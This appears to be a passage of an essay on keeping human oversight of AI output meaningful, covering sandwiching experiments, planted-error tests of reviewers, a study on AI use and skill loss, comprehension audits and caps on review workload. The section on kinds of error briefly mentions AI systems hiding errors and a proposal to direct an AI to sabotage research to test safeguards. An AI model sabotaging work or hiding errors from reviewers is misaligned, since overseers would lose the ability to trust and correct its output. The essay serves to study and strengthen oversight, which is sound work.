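In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, perhaps by accepting only answers that it gives consistently and supports with plausible evidence. Clinicians then grade the advice. The aim is to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could later use it where no expert can grade the advice.

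Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial was simpler. It used published answer keys instead of experts, and participants could question a chat model but not retrain it. With the model's help, people got about three-quarters of the specialist exam questions right, and about the same share of the story questions. The help closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people's scores and published estimates of experts' scores on the exam questions, and just over 60% of it on the story questions.

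On the exam questions, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did. The researchers also combined four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The combined confidence was close to 100% for 84 exam answers, about 16 of which were wrong. On the stories, participants' average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their actual accuracy, perhaps because they could look up the model's quotations in the text.

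Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which hardly improved their scores but showed them which strategies worked. People supervising a model on questions without known answers would have to decide for themselves when a method had become reliable enough to use.

In later experiments with a similar structure, Palod and colleagues tested school-leavers on engineering exam problems, and Carro and colleagues had people judge debates about unfamiliar science. The gains were smaller than in 2022, and people in both experiments were right at most about 60% of the time. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but these results are a reason not to expect large gains everywhere.

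### When no expert can judge the output

Sandwiching gives direct evidence only about tasks that someone can already judge. To apply its results to a system that surpasses every expert, we have to assume that a method's success depends on how far the model is ahead of its reader, not on how advanced the work is.

Researchers could test part of this assumption by repeating the sandwiching experiment at increasing levels of expertise. School pupils would oversee a model on undergraduate questions, then undergraduates on professional questions, then professionals on research questions. If accuracy held steady, it would be more reasonable to expect the method to work one level higher. If accuracy fell at each step, nobody should rely on the method beyond the last level tested.

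Even a consistent result would leave two doubts. Bowman and colleagues point out that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so their model had in effect been trained on the task, while oversight matters most on tasks unlike a model's training. The second doubt is that their model, though unreliable, was not trying to mislead anyone. They suggest debate as a harder test, because one side has an incentive to argue for the wrong answer.

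Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later. An official could test a way of presenting forecasts on questions that have since been settled, provided that the model has no access to the outcome and the reader doesn't know it. An experiment can also show whether an answer is right, although someone has to interpret the result correctly. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. They note that later scrutiny of how it identified the compounds showed how much its success depended on trustworthy measurement.

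### Planting errors

A tester can plant an error in a piece of work without being able to judge the whole of it. Someone who could never check a 200-page proof can reverse an inequality in it and know what a careful reader should find. Planting errors, as Leike suggested, is therefore one of the few ways to measure how often readers accept flawed work when no one available can judge the whole work.

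Ordinary records can't measure them, because a firm learns only about the errors that somebody catches. Naito puts this in symbols. If reviewers receive V outputs, a share p of them are wrong, and reviewers detect a share d of the wrong ones, then:

- errors the firm sees = V × p × d
- errors that get through = V × p × (1 − d)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 60. If the reviewers become overloaded and catch only 30, the firm records half as many errors and the work appears to have improved, even though the number of missed errors has risen from 40 to 70. If the firm planted errors, it would know how many there were to find.

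A test should mix altered and unaltered outputs at random, without telling readers which are which, and record four things:

- False acceptances are the altered outputs that readers accept, as a share of all altered outputs.
- False rejections are the unaltered outputs that readers reject, as a share of all unaltered outputs.
- Time per item is how long each verdict took.
- Confidence is how likely the reader thinks it is that the verdict is right, stated before they learn the answer. If readers are right on only 80% of the verdicts they call 99% certain, the firm can't use their confidence to decide what needs a second look.

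Readers should also mark where they think the fault is. Otherwise, someone who rejects an altered program because of an imaginary problem elsewhere would get credit for finding the real one.

When nobody can judge the work, the unaltered outputs are the less reliable half of the test because some may contain genuine errors. If a reader rejects one, the tester has to investigate the complaint before counting it as a false rejection.

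### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reader misses a share m of errors of a certain kind. If a tester plants n such errors, chosen independently and at random, the chance that the reader catches them all is (1 − m)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 5% and 59 planted errors, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%, and it is lower for higher miss rates. So if the reader catches all 59, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the reader's miss rate for that kind of error is below 5%.

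A reader who misses one or two errors can meet the same standard only in a larger test. Before the test starts, the tester has to choose its size and how many misses to allow.

| Miss rate to rule out | Errors to plant if the reader misses none | If the reader misses one | If the reader misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 | 628 |

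These tests take a long time when the outputs are long. A reviewer who gets an hour for each 10,000-line change would need 118 hours, or about three working weeks, to review 59 altered changes and 59 unaltered ones. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% would take 15 weeks. A firm could share the work among several reviewers, but the result would then describe their average, and one careless reviewer could go unnoticed.

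### Errors of a different kind

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are a random sample of the errors the reader will face. If all 59 were counting mistakes, the result would not show whether the reader can find missing security checks, which takes different knowledge. If the 59 were variations on three basic mistakes, the effective sample size would be closer to three than to 59.

A reader's test score can differ greatly from the share of real errors they catch. For example, a reader might catch every contradiction but only 39% of omissions, the share people caught in Park and colleagues' experiment. This reader would get a perfect score on a test containing only contradictions, but would miss about 30% of all real errors if half were omissions and half were contradictions.

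A firm can plant 59 of each kind of error it fears, or 354 errors for six kinds, but it can't plant kinds that nobody has thought of. Errors that an AI system has learned to hide are also hard to imitate, because the system may hide them very differently from how a tester would. One partial remedy is to have an AI system hide the errors. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and others called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and sees whether the usual safeguards catch it. Bodkin and colleagues read the proposal as mainly testing automated safeguards, not the people involved.

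Chan and others also propose examining past real defects to see who had reviewed them and how long it took to find them. These errors are realistic, but the records leave out any that nobody has found yet.

How often errors occur matters as well as their kind. Naito cites research showing that people searching for something rare miss it disproportionately often. A reader who knows that half the items in a test are faulty will probably be more alert than at work, where perhaps one in 50 is. Testers can plant errors in ordinary work at the ordinary rate, but at one in 50 they would need 2,950 items to include 59 errors. They also need a dependable way to remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

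### Whether using AI reduces understanding

A reviewer may notice a reversed inequality by comparing two lines, without understanding why the method works. A test that uses planted errors therefore doesn't show whether reviewers understand the output well enough to see what would follow if an assumption changed.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people understand code less well when an AI helps them write it. Fifty-two developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

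The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The gap is about 15% of the total score, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17%, as does Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The 15% figure agrees with the group averages of roughly 50% and 65% that The Decoder takes from the paper's chart. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI group was slightly faster, but not by a statistically significant amount.

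Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
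| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious or able developers may have asked better questions. The randomised comparison between the two halves is much stronger evidence, but it covers only about an hour's work by people learning something new, so it doesn't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which need fewer instructions than a chat assistant, but they didn't test this.

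Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show how hard it is to test people working without AI. In one pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work unaided used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment service and watched screen recordings to check that participants followed the rules.

### Comprehension audits

If people keep handing more work to AI, at some point they may understand too little for their approval to mean anything. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lin and others propose that such a point exists and call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Lin and others suggest checking periodically, without AI help, whether people are still above it, and having institutions step in when they are not. Bodkin and colleagues object that the proposal doesn't say how an AI company should run the checks or what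 it must do when people fail.

Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, fills in those details. Independent auditors choose and study a piece of research or engineering, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models. They then hold a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence, to question the people who directed the work and accepted its results. The team gets too little notice to catch up on what it doesn't know. Its members may use AI to find and display material, but not to analyse it or produce answers.

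No one person has to know everything, but for each important aspect somebody in the room must be able to answer. The required depth varies:

- The team needs a deep understanding of the design, of how the software behaves, and of the process that led to the result.
- It needs good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- It needs only limited knowledge of why the AI model itself behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that.

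The auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since. A team can fail for a single critical gap in its understanding. The company must then pause all releases of systems that depend on the work, including internal releases, until the team has closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. Individuals face no penalty, because fear of one would encourage people to hide what they don't know.

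The audits are still a proposal. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has real-world experience with them and that the grading criteria are immature. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits. If one team in ten would fail, 22 audits would have a 90% chance of including at least one failure. The pilot would take two auditors about three months, or about 45 hours of their combined time per audit. They would grade separately, and the criteria would count as clear enough if their grades agreed at least 90% of the time.

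Bodkin and colleagues concede that if every team in a pilot passed, it could mean either that the teams understood their work or that the audit couldn't detect when they didn't. Auditors could tell which by including some teams that had read only a summary of their work, much as planting errors tests the auditors. If those teams passed too, the questions would be too easy.

### Limiting how much work arrives

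Naito argues that where mistakes do severe harm, institutions can't rely on human content review to keep up with AI output. Substantive review is possible only if V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' total time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. More accurate AI may not help either. If applications to a regulator triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half.

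Some evidence suggests that reviewers check less thoroughly when they have less time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application. These examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Naito wants institutions to protect human review by admitting only as much work as reviewers can examine properly. A patent office might fix review time at 100 hours a week and limit how many applications each verified person can submit. It could also score applications by features that a program can count, such as length and number of claims, and make unusually burdensome ones harder to submit. The office would admit applications without having a person or an AI judge their content first.

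Naito's simulations suggest that combining limits with scoring would delay overload by a median of three years compared with adding reviewers alone. But the simulations rely on assumed ranges, and most of the advantage disappears if applicants learn to game the score within about six years. Naito thinks they may do so in one or two, and therefore treats the limit on submissions and the cap on review time as the robust parts of the design.

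| | Bodkin and colleagues | Naito |
|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Leading AI companies | Patent offices, courts, journals |
| Main measure | Question teams about a sample of their work | Admit only what reviewers have time for |
| When people can't keep up | Pause releases until they understand | Make the excess work wait |
| Main cost | Expert auditors' time | Delay, including for good work |
| Main weakness | Most work goes unaudited | Reviewers may use their time badly |

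The proposals conflict less than they seem to. Naito assumes that outsiders can submit as much as they like, but a software firm decides how many agents to run, so it can limit their output without scoring submissions. A limit would give the reviewer of a 10,000-line change more than an hour, but it wouldn't show that the reviewer used the time to find errors or understand the change.

Naito recommends setting the cap on reviewers' workload from records of how error rates rise with workload, and using planted errors to detect any later decline in reviewers' performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 90% of planted errors when they handle two changes a week, 88% at three and 60% at four. The firm should then set the cap at three and leave the rest of its agents' work unmerged, even if its competitors merge more.
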